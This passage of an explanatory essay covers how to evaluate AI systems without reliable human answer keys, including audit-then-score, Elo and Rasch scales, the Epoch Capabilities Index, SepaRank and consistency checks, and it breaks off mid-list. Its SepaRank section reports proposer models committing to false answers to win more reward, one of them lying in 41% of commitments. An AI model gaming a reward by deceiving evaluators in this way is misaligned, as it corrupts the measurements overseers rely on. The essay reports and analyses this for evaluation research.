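Suppose that 90% of the items in a yes-or-no test are easy and 10% are hard. A very large number of annotators label the test. Each is right on 97% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Their average accuracy is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.913

The majority is right on almost every easy item and wrong on almost every hard one. A model that copies the majority is therefore right 90.0% of the time, slightly less often than the average annotator.

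Xu and colleagues' method gives the opposite result. Two annotators agree on 94.2% of the easy items and 52% of the hard ones, or 90.0% overall. The upper bound on their average accuracy is therefore about 0.948. The model agrees with the majority on every item, so its lower bound is 1.00.

| | Bound from the method | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | At most 0.948 | 0.913 |
| Model | At least 1.00 | 0.900 |

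With 10,000 items, the formula gives more than 99.9999% confidence in this false conclusion. The annotators' successes are positively correlated, as the upper bound requires, because they tend to be right on the same easy items. But the assumption behind the lower bound fails, because whenever the key is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer. The model's score is therefore 10 points higher than its accuracy.

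Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail on some tasks, such as when annotators collude. In this example the assumptions failed without collusion, because the hard items fooled most people in the same way and the model learned from those people.

No one can detect the error from the labels alone. On each hard item, 60% of the annotators gave one answer and 40% gave the other. If the more popular answer had been correct, the labels would be the same, but the annotators' average accuracy would be 93.3% and the model's would be 100%. Any method that uses only the labels reaches the same conclusion in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

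### Estimating each annotator's errors

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they assess diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. They often use latent class models, which treat the patient's true condition as unknown and estimate the error rates that best explain the test results. The same models apply to annotators. The simplest version assumes that errors are independent once the truth is fixed.

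For example, suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate when the correct answer is yes and when it is no. Define an annotator's skill as *s* = 2*a* − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. If two annotators agree at a rate *A*, then

2*A* − 1 = *s*₁ × *s*₂

Suppose the first and second annotators agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products of their skills are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

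*s*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64

The first annotator's skill is 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which assumes that all three do better than guessing, gives 80% and 70% for the others. A tester can include the model as another annotator and compare it with the best person, which Xu and colleagues' method can't do.

But this calculation also fails on the false certificate. For the model and any two of the annotators, it gives an estimated accuracy of 98% for the model and 95% for the annotators, when the true figures are 90% and 91%. The errors aren't independent, because they are concentrated on the hard items. Medical tests can have the same problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that several tests may measure the same biomarker, or may all lose sensitivity depending on how severe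 the disease is.

More complex models allow for such dependence. One of them, GLAD, estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's expertise (*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, 2026). But Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the estimates are sensitive to the kind of dependence assumed, and statisticians can rarely tell from the data which kind is right. van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, found that standard tests of model fit have trouble detecting violations of a model's assumptions.

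Knowing the truth for some cases helps a lot. Albert and Dodd later studied the use of a perfect test on a fraction of the patients. According to a summary by the NIH, the US medical research agency, testing even a small percentage this way made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

Xu and colleagues also recommend collecting some correct answers to check their assumptions. The informative items are those where the key is wrong, because a tester can count how often the model repeats the key's mistake. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, the tester has to check about 400 random items to find 20 errors.

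### Waiting for the outcome

In medicine, the correct answer sometimes becomes known later. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot on a scan was cancer, and following patients for several years shows who became ill. Researchers can then score both the doctors and the model against these outcomes, instead of using the doctors' judgments as the answer key.

This works only if the choice of whom to test doesn't favour the doctors. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 50 of them have cancer. The doctors send 100 people for a biopsy, including 40 of the 50. If everyone without a biopsy counts as healthy, the doctors appear to have found every cancer. If a model finds all 50, the ten that the doctors missed count as false alarms.

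A fairer study would offer a biopsy to everyone the doctors or the model flagged. If the doctors find 40 cancers and the model finds 45, the model has found 12.5% more, however many both missed. The study also has to compare how many unnecessary biopsies each led to, because a model that flagged everyone would find every cancer.

Following all the patients for a few years can reveal cancers that both the model and the doctors missed. But some of the cancers found this way will have started after the scan, and slow-growing ones may still be hidden. Treatment can also change the outcome. If a model predicts a heart attack and the patient takes medicine that prevents it, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. And by the time the results arrive, the hospital may be using a newer model.

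### Re-examining disputed labels

Another option is to let the model challenge the key. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does this, using a procedure called "audit-then-score", for a test of whether claims in AI-written research reports are supported by the scientific literature. A model that disagrees with a label must submit evidence, which an auditor compares with the existing reason for the label. If the model's case is stronger, the auditor changes the label. The model is scored only after these corrections.

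The first labels came from PhD-level specialists, who judged reports on questions they had proposed in their own fields. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the others to measure the specialists' accuracy. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of them correctly. Their error rate on ordinary claims could be different, because Huang and colleagues had planted errors in 120 of the hidden claims. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%.

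The specialists then audited three AI agents in turn, each stronger than the last. Label accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The three audits together took about a third of the specialists' total time, since they only had to recheck disputed claims.

| What happened in the first audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|
| Specialist and agent were both right | 44.8% |
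| Specialist was wrong and accepted the agent's correct answer | 22.4% |
| Specialist was right and rejected the agent's wrong answer | 13.3% |
| Specialist and agent were both wrong | 11.2% |
| Specialist was wrong and rejected the agent's correct answer | 5.6% |
| Specialist was right and accepted the agent's wrong answer | 2.8% |

Auditors can reject a better answer, as they did in 5.6% of cases, but the 11.2% is a bigger problem for judging the model. If the model and the key make the same mistake, there is no dispute, so nobody re-examines the label. In the false certificate example, the model agrees with the key on every item, so there would be no audit.

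Auditing only the items where the model and the key disagree can also make the model's score less accurate, even as it makes the key more accurate. Take a yes-or-no test of 100 items, ten of which have wrong labels. Suppose the model correctly answers 81 of the 90 items with correct labels and five of the ten with wrong labels. Its true accuracy is 86%. Its score is also 86%, because five of its right answers are marked wrong and five of its wrong answers are marked right. A perfect auditor then corrects the five wrong labels that the model disagreed with. The key's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the model's score rises to 91%, five points above its true accuracy.

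On every label that is still wrong, the model has made the same mistake. This violates the assumption behind Xu and colleagues' lower bound, so a tester can't safely use an audited score as a lower bound. The same problem may affect some of Huang and colleagues' results on other tests. After they re-examined disagreements, their estimate of their fact-checking agent's accuracy rose by about 10 points on SciFact, to 94.7%, and by 11 points on Factcheck-Bench, to 93.0%. Some of the increase probably reflects real errors in the keys, but the higher figures still count any mistakes the agent shares with the keys as correct.

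Repeated audits could also gradually adapt the key to the way the challenging models reason. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts re-audit the key whenever changes affect more than 5% of the labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a broader check, in which a language model reviewed every label in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, five times. It flagged the labels that it judged wrong in a clinically significant way in at least four of the reviews. This can catch mistakes that the tested model shares with the key, but only if the reviewing model doesn't make them too.

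A remedy that takes less work is to have experts re-examine a random sample of the items on which the model and the key agree. In the 100-item example, the two agree on 91 items after the audit, and both are wrong on five of them. In a larger test with the same proportions, a random sample of 200 agreements would contain about 11 shared mistakes, enough to estimate roughly how much to subtract from the model's score.

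## How can systems be ranked once they pass the best humans?

Chess programs have long been better than the best human players, but they are still easy to rank because they play each other. A contest between two systems doesn't require an answer key or a human score. Testers can apply the same idea to language models by treating questions as opponents or by having the models write questions for each other.

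### From results to ratings

Most rating systems use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a strength. If A's strength is *a* and B's is *b*, then A beats B with probability

*a*/(*a* + *b*)

A player three times as strong as her opponent wins 75% of their games, which is odds of 3 to 1. If A is three times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, then A is nine times as strong as C and should win 90% of their games. The model therefore predicts results even between players who have never met.

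The Elo system used in chess is the same model on a different scale. A rating of *R* stands for a strength of 10^(*R*/400). Putting this into the formula above gives A's expected score,

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is A's rating minus B's, and a draw counts as half a win. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The best programs are about 863 points ahead of the best human, so

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−863/400)) ≈ 1/1.007 ≈ 0.993

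If the human never won a game, this would mean about one draw in every 72.

Such a gap is better measured through players of intermediate strength than in a direct match between the two. In a direct match of 100 games, 99 wins and one draw for the program would imply a gap of 920 points. A second draw would cut the estimate to 798, and 100 wins would make the best estimate infinite. With intermediate players, the same 863 points can be split into four steps of about 216 each. At each step the stronger player scores 78%, which a tester can measure fairly precisely in a few hundred games.

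### Connecting people and programs

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would change no predictions. The zero point is therefore a convention, and two groups that never play each other have separate zero points. Their results give no way to compare a rating in one group with a rating in the other.

Chess players mostly earn their ratings against other people, while programs are rated mostly against other programs. Even if someone aligned the two lists correctly one year, they would drift apart. Suppose a boy enters the human pool at 1,500, improves to 2,000 and then gives up chess. The 500 points he won from other players leave the pool with him, so the remaining players have lower ratings although they play as well as before. If nothing similar happens among the programs, the gap between the lists grows even if the programs play no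 better.

The remedy is an anchor, a human result on the same scale as the systems' results. For chess, that means regular games between people and some of the programs. The best chess program is far enough ahead that the anchor doesn't have to be exact. If the lists had drifted by 200 points and the true gap were 663, the program would still be expected to score 0.978 points per game against the best human. But a system that seems 50 points ahead of people could easily be behind them after the same drift.

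### When the order goes in a circle

Predictions for players who have never met also assume that odds multiply, which isn't always true. Suppose program A scores 75% against program B, and B scores 75% against a human champion. Each score corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so the ratings predict odds of 9 to 1 for A against the champion, or a score of 90%. But the champion may have found a weakness in A that B doesn't exploit, and score 60% against A.

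Even if a tester arranges the missing games between A and the champion, with as many as for each other pair, the best-fitting ratings still put A about 70 points ahead of her. They predict that A will score 60% against her, but A actually scores 40%. No three ratings can represent a circle in which each player tends to beat the next, so even the best fit is inaccurate.

If program B beats people and program A beats B, the inference that A also beats people is safest when the two programs win in similar ways and the ratings have correctly predicted the results of other pairings. An important claim also needs some direct games against people who have had time to look for A's weaknesses.

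### Questions as opponents

Most AI tests consist of questions, not opponents. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each question a rating too. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, someone of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

This is the Elo formula with a larger unit, equal to about 174 Elo points. The person "beats" the question by answering it correctly, and has an even chance of doing so when their ability equals the question's difficulty.

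A statistician estimates the abilities and difficulties together, so the test-takers don't all have to answer the same questions. Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and the questions within each test are equally difficult. The hard test is two units harder. A new model that takes only the hard test and gets 50% is two units better than the old one, and we'd expect it to get 88% on the easy test.

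The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which "stitches" results together so that models can share a scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* as

1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The extra term *α* is the slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

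The scale needs two fixed points to define its zero and unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These "anchor models" don't tie the index to human results. It is fitted only to models' benchmark scores, and no human has a score on it.

A single ECI score can't describe how people compare with these models, because the result depends on which test we use to calculate it. Crowd workers score about 77% on the first version of ARC-AGI, which the formula converts to an ECI of about 151, just above GPT-5. But they score only 34.5% on MMLU, a quiz across many subjects, which would put them far below GPT-5.

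### Putting people on the scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to solve this by entering groups of people into the fit as if they were models. Domain experts scored 2.54 on the original scale, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. Committees of experts scored 2.97, and top performers scored 4.53.

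These positions are less reliable than they look. Most groups had only two to four scores. On one mathematics test, the "top performer" was a single three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the "skilled generalist" was a single doctoral student. The researchers also removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, average people ranked above domain experts, because average people had mostly taken tests of this kind, while the more skilled groups had mostly taken difficult scientific ones.

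The same group's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaced the single ability with four. Each test-taker has a separate score for each, and each benchmark has weights that determine how much each ability counts. The best models' position relative to people now varies:

| Ability | Where the best models stood in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
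| Long practical tasks on a computer | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had tested the newest models |

This picture is more believable, but the data are too sparse to support it without further assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without added assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of four abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and nudged the fit toward placing each new model above its predecessor. This means the order of those human groups was assumed rather than learned from the data.

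Even then, four of the ten runs placed people at different levels but fit the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles but close to passing every human group on long practical tasks. More human scores would help most here, especially from experts on easy tests and average people on hard ones.

A scale can also lack a human position even when every task includes a human result. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, compares each AI agent's work with a human reference solution. Its index combines the margins by which agents beat or miss that reference. The reference has no score because its code can't beat itself. Readers can see on which tasks an agent beat the reference, but not where a typical programmer would fall on the scale.

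### When everyone gets full marks

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years, which means that leading systems score too near the maximum for the test to separate them. The formula shows why this happens:

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

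Rising from 140 to 150 on the stitched scale adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI, while rising from 160 to 170 adds about four. With 100 questions, the standard error at 96% is about two points, so chance could hide most of that four-point gain. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. A stitched scale therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests that someone is able to write and mark.

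Two models with full marks may still have reached their answers differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts, the records of how models worked through each question, show which model is more capable. To imitate saturation with past models, the researchers took models from the half-year before each period as references and picked out the questions that the three best references had all answered correctly. Using only correct answers to those easy questions, they tried to predict how well newer models would do on the rest.

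The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and assesses which shows more ability. Over 16 newer models, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This is 5.3 times lower, but squaring exaggerates the difference. In units of ability, the typical error was about 0.51 instead of 1.17, or 2.3 times lower.

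The baseline was also easy to beat. Because all the models had full marks, it assigned each new model the average ability of the older ones, although new models are usually better. A baseline that assumed progress would continue at its recent pace would be harder to beat. Still, pairwise judging clearly provided useful information about ability in coding and cybersecurity. Its errors were also lower than the baseline's in science and mathematics, but not by a statistically significant amount.

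The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. When the researchers applied it to mathematics in early 2025, using late-2024 models as references, it rated five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On a Rasch scale, an error of that size means predicting that a model will answer a question correctly 5% to 11% of the time when it actually does so half the time. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three ordinary ones released in the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error.

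This failure is worrying because the method missed a large jump in ability when a warning would have been most useful. Another obstacle is that companies often don't release their models' reasoning. Without it, errors in coding, cybersecurity and science rose three- to fourfold. However, on six closed models tested in coding, pairwise judging still did better than the baseline without seeing their reasoning.

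Transcripts can't replace hard questions for long, either. The researchers knew the reference models' abilities because harder questions with known answers existed. If nobody could write such questions any more, each generation of models would have to be judged against estimates of the previous generation's abilities, and errors could build up.

### Questions that models write for each other

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos et al., 2026) argues that people will eventually be unable to write questions that are both hard enough and possible to verify. It proposes having models write the questions and scoring each model on how well its questions separate other models. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) raises the same concern but proposes critique-resilient benchmarking, in which answers have to withstand criticism.

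A simple duel would invite cheating. One model could ask "What number am I thinking of?", or multiply two huge primes and ask its opponent to find them. It would win without being any cleverer. Han and colleagues' protocol, SepaRank, puts each question to several models at once:

1. A proposer writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which the solvers can't see.
2. Each solver gives a probability that the committed answer is yes.
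3. The proposer earns more the more widely those probabilities are spread.
4. Each solver gets a Brier score against the committed answer, so the best strategy is to report what it really believes.

*Measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, gives the proposer's reward as four times the variance of the solvers' probabilities. Suppose three solvers give "yes" a probability of 90% and two give it 10%. The average is 58%, the variance is 0.154 and the reward is 0.61. If the committed answer is yes, the first three solvers lose 0.01 each and the other two lose 0.81 each. For a question about a secret number, sensible solvers all say 50%, so the variance is zero and the proposer gets nothing.

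After each round, SepaRank converts a model's results as proposer and as solver into standard deviations above or below the field's average, then averages the two. It ranks models by their totals over all rounds. It gradually picks stronger models more often as solvers, to stop proposers from merely separating strong models from weak ones.

*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, the researchers' own blog post, describes a trial with 11 models from five companies. The models played ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers per question and reasoning set to the minimum. In one version the proposers wrote small Python programs that return 0 or 1, and in the other they asked questions in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both, and GPT-4o mini came last. It was often confidently wrong, and its average loss was 0.388, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%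 every time.

The ranking broadly agreed with existing tests. Its correlation was 0.94 with an average of other benchmarks, 0.91 with the science test GPQA Diamond, 0.70 with the mathematics competition AIME and 0.61 with GSM-Symbolic. A version with reasoning turned on had a correlation of 0.95 with a general factor calculated from the benchmarks. With only eleven models, however, these estimates are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.78 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.94, and about 0.02 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.61. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a range of ability where people can still write good tests, so it can't confirm that the ranking would stay accurate beyond that range.

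### Rewarding false answers

SepaRank has no judge, so a proposer can commit to a false answer. One proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". SepaRank then marks any solver who answers "yes" as wrong.

The researchers could check the commitments about Python programs by running the code. About 87% were honest, but the false ones earned 2.4 times as much proposer reward. A likely reason is that false commitments split the solvers into those who worked out what the program returns and those who expected a lie. A solver who correctly works out that a program returns 1 and assigns that answer a 95% probability loses 0.0025 if the proposer was honest and 0.90 if it wasn't.

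GPT-5.5 won overall and was the least honest proposer, with 41% of its commitments false, according to the summary. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time and added helpful comments to 92% of its programs. It came third as a solver but only fifth overall, because its questions were too easy to produce disagreement. The 2.4-fold advantage of false commitments may partly reflect which models lied, since a strong proposer might have earned more anyway. But GPT-5.5 alternated true and false commitments on the same type of program, which suggests that it benefited from being unpredictable.

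Predicting whether an opponent will lie takes some intelligence, but most people want to know something else about a model's reasoning. For programs, the easy fix is to score the solvers against what the code returns. Open-ended questions, which are the reason for using a protocol without a judge, have no such check. Copying is a problem there too. The summary reports that duplicates rose from 3% of the ordinary-language questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

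### Order, distance and people

The most reliable part of a ranking is the order of the systems, as long as their scores aren't too close. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is uncertain. Both systems are more clearly ahead of o1-mini, whose interval ends at 138.0.

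Distances between scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its index, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. One example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. If the relationship held, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, a sevenfold increase. The same progress would then be linear on Epoch's index and exponential in time horizon. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises this possibility for measures of intelligence generally.

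*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar objection to Elo. If someone's chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, her rating rises by the same amount each time, but she hasn't necessarily learned the same amount of mathematics. Elo ratings measure the gap between two competitors by the chance that one beats the other, which is useful for predicting contests and not much else.

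None of these distances shows how the systems compare with people. A league of weak chess programs could have the same spread of ratings as a league of the best ones. SepaRank's scores are even more relative, because they average zero across the field in every round. If all 11 models became far more capable, their totals might not change. No people played in the experiment, so it can't show where a person would have ranked.

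An anchor would settle that, but it becomes less informative as the questions get harder. Suppose people get none of 20 equally hard questions right and a system gets half of them. With 95% confidence, people's chance of success on such a question is below 14%, which puts them at least 1.8 units below the system's estimated ability on the Rasch scale, but the gap could also be five units or fifty. To measure the gap, a tester needs easier questions that people sometimes answer correctly, and a series of systems or tests that connects those questions to the hard ones.

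## What can people still check when they cannot judge the whole answer?

A judge who relies on human practice may mark a better answer as wrong. In Manheim's example, a researcher in 1970 could have tested a chess program by asking grandmasters to grade its moves, and for decades the grades would have ranked programs well. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Ten years later, the programs all played better than the grandmasters, so the grades would have been meaningless.

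Suppose a grandmaster finds the best move in 70% of difficult positions, and she scores programs by how often they choose the same move she does. A program that imitates her scores 90%. A much stronger program finds the best move in 95% of these positions. If its mistakes are independent of hers, she and the program both find the best move in 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of positions, and they occasionally choose the same bad move. The stronger program therefore scores about 67%, and she would conclude that it is the weaker of the two.

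Manheim's medical examples have the same kind of judge. If a model spots a cancer that no radiologist can see, the finding is recorded as a false alarm, and Manheim doubts that anyone would go back a year later to check. Treatment is harder to check, because if a model recommends a drug that doctors consider wrong for the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it and nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

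Manheim exempts from his argument fields where systems compete, where someone can check the result (as in mathematics), or where people can measure outcomes such as road accidents. The argument applies where an expert's opinion is the only measure of the answer, and it is strongest when the judge sees the answer without the reasons. A grandmaster who dislikes a move may change her mind when the program shows her how the game would continue. But a system can talk a judge into accepting a bad answer. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, audiences mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

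Researchers have looked for smaller questions that a judge can settle without knowing how good the whole answer is, such as whether several answers contradict each other or whether one step is wrong.

### Answers that cannot all be right

A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If she says 40%, at least one of her forecasts is wrong, and we can tell without knowing anything about football. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this example and turns the idea into a general test.

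Let *f* be the system and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be its inputs. The tester needs a relation *P* between inputs and a relation *Q* between outputs, chosen so that whenever *P* holds for the inputs, *Q* must hold for the correct answers. The system is consistent if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

In the football example, *P* means that the first event can't happen without the second, and *Q* means that the first probability is no higher than the second. If *P* holds, correct answers would satisfy *Q*. So if *Q* fails, at least one of the system's answers is wrong, though the tester doesn't know which.

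Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Nobody knows the right rating for a complicated position, but even an amateur knows some changes to the position that should leave the rating the same, after allowing for whose turn it is.

| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating differed by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 |
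|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Leela's evaluation normally changes slightly after a recommended move, since the result becomes clearer as the game goes on. A change of 0.5 is serious because it amounts to 25 percentage points in the chance of winning if the chance of a draw stays the same. Only 0.03% of recommended moves led to a change that large, but that is about 120 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, it gave Black no chance of winning because White could now checkmate.

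The first row looks worst partly because Fluri and colleagues tried seven rotations and reflections of each board and recorded the largest difference. They also placed the pieces at random, and such boards rarely occur in real games.

The chess engine Leela rated boards more consistently when it searched more positions. It normally evaluated 400 positions before rating a board. When it evaluated only one, its rating changed by more than 0.1 after 32.9% of recommended moves, compared with 2.6% at 400 positions and 0.5% at 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 cut the number of inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on their size. If the slowest of these trends continued, removing nine-tenths of the remaining differences above 0.05 would take roughly 80 times as much search.

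Random testing also misses many of the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues wrote a search program that repeatedly altered and recombined the boards on which Leela's outputs were most inconsistent. It found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

The same approach works when people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but granted it when they gave the suspect a worse criminal record. Lawyers can recognize this as an error even if they disagree about who should get bail.

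### A contradiction proves more than agreement does

Leela is still superhuman at chess, though these failures show that its rating of a position is not always reliable. Grandmasters might contradict themselves more often than Leela, but Fluri and colleagues tested only programs.

Consistency is also a poor measure of playing strength. Fluri and colleagues took two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman program, and adjusted how far each could search until it scored about evenly against Leela. One version rated positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by chess experts. Playing the recommended move shifted the rating by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions for the neural network version and 1.6% for the rule-based one. The rule-based version searched about 50 times as many positions to reach the same strength, which probably explains why it was more consistent.

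One contradiction proves an error, but passing any number of checks doesn't prove that the answers are right. In 400,000 positions, swapping the two sides never changed the chess engine Leela's rating by more than 0.75. With 95% confidence, the rate of larger changes is below about one in 130,000 for similar positions. But if Leela overvalued bishops by the same amount for both players, its ratings would be wrong in thousands of positions, and swapping the sides would never reveal the error.

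### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Passing a check could still be useful evidence if accurate systems tend to contradict themselves less. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on events from mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts, using a set of bets called a Dutch book.

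In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) describe a model that put the chance of a share's return falling in one range at 40.00%, in the neighbouring range at 38.33%, and in the two ranges combined at 81.67%. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A gambler could buy a bet that pays $1 on each narrow range for 78.33 cents in total, and sell a bet that pays $1 on the combined range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in either range, she collects a dollar and pays one out. Otherwise, none of the bets pays out. She keeps 3.34 cents in both cases.

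Paleka and colleagues compared these profits with the models' Brier scores, the usual measure of forecasting error. A positive correlation in this table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
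| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first rule looks like an excellent guide to accuracy. Its correlation of 0.92 is the best result from ten rules and a small group of forecasters, so it probably overstates the relationship, but the rule also did well on the news questions. The combined score is a weaker guide. For comparison, the models' error rates on the MMLU quiz had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their forecasting errors.

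Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship between consistency and accuracy among 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 14 related questions about a share's next-day return, each in a separate session, and repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers ranged from 0.2% of the stake for the most consistent model to 19.9% for the least. Brier scores, which measure forecast error, varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

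The result also depends on how the tester asks the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15, saw all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, so a tester who wants to find contradictions has to ask related questions separately. The profit rose when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%.

Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. A more direct test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether its forecasts improve. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini by adjusting its answers to related questions to make them more consistent. The adjusted answers broke the targeted rules less often, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together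 with its opposite. Serious contradictions between its forecasts for an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between its answers to two wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that training a model with two penalties, one for probabilities that a gambler could exploit and one based on the Brier score, raised its accuracy on facts from 83.2% to 84.8%. But the paper warns that larger models seem more coherent at least partly because they become "more confidently degenerate", which its measure can't distinguish from real improvement.

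A forecaster can easily be consistent but useless. One who answers 50% to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Andrews and Sarkar imagine another who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, and no gambler can build a Dutch book against her. If developers start training models to pass consistency checks, the correlation between consistency and accuracy could weaken or disappear.

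Andrews and Sarkar also checked forecasts of events that are still years away. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7% to 0.8% of the stake, compared with 0.2% for forecasts of the next day's returns.

### Looking for one mistake

Rival systems can also search a single answer for errors. A mathematician who can't certify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that a particular line doesn't follow from the one before. Marro and colleagues' critique-resilient benchmarking is based on this idea.

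A witness is evidence that proves an answer wrong and that a checker can verify by looking at only a small part of the answer. It could be a counterexample to a lemma, an input on which a program fails, or two statements that contradict each other. An answer is critique-resilient if, within a fixed budget of effort, a given set of critics can't produce a witness against it that a given checker upholds. This test requires no answer key, and critics can also object that the answer is too obscure to check.

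The procedure has six steps:

1. A model writes a question and answers it.
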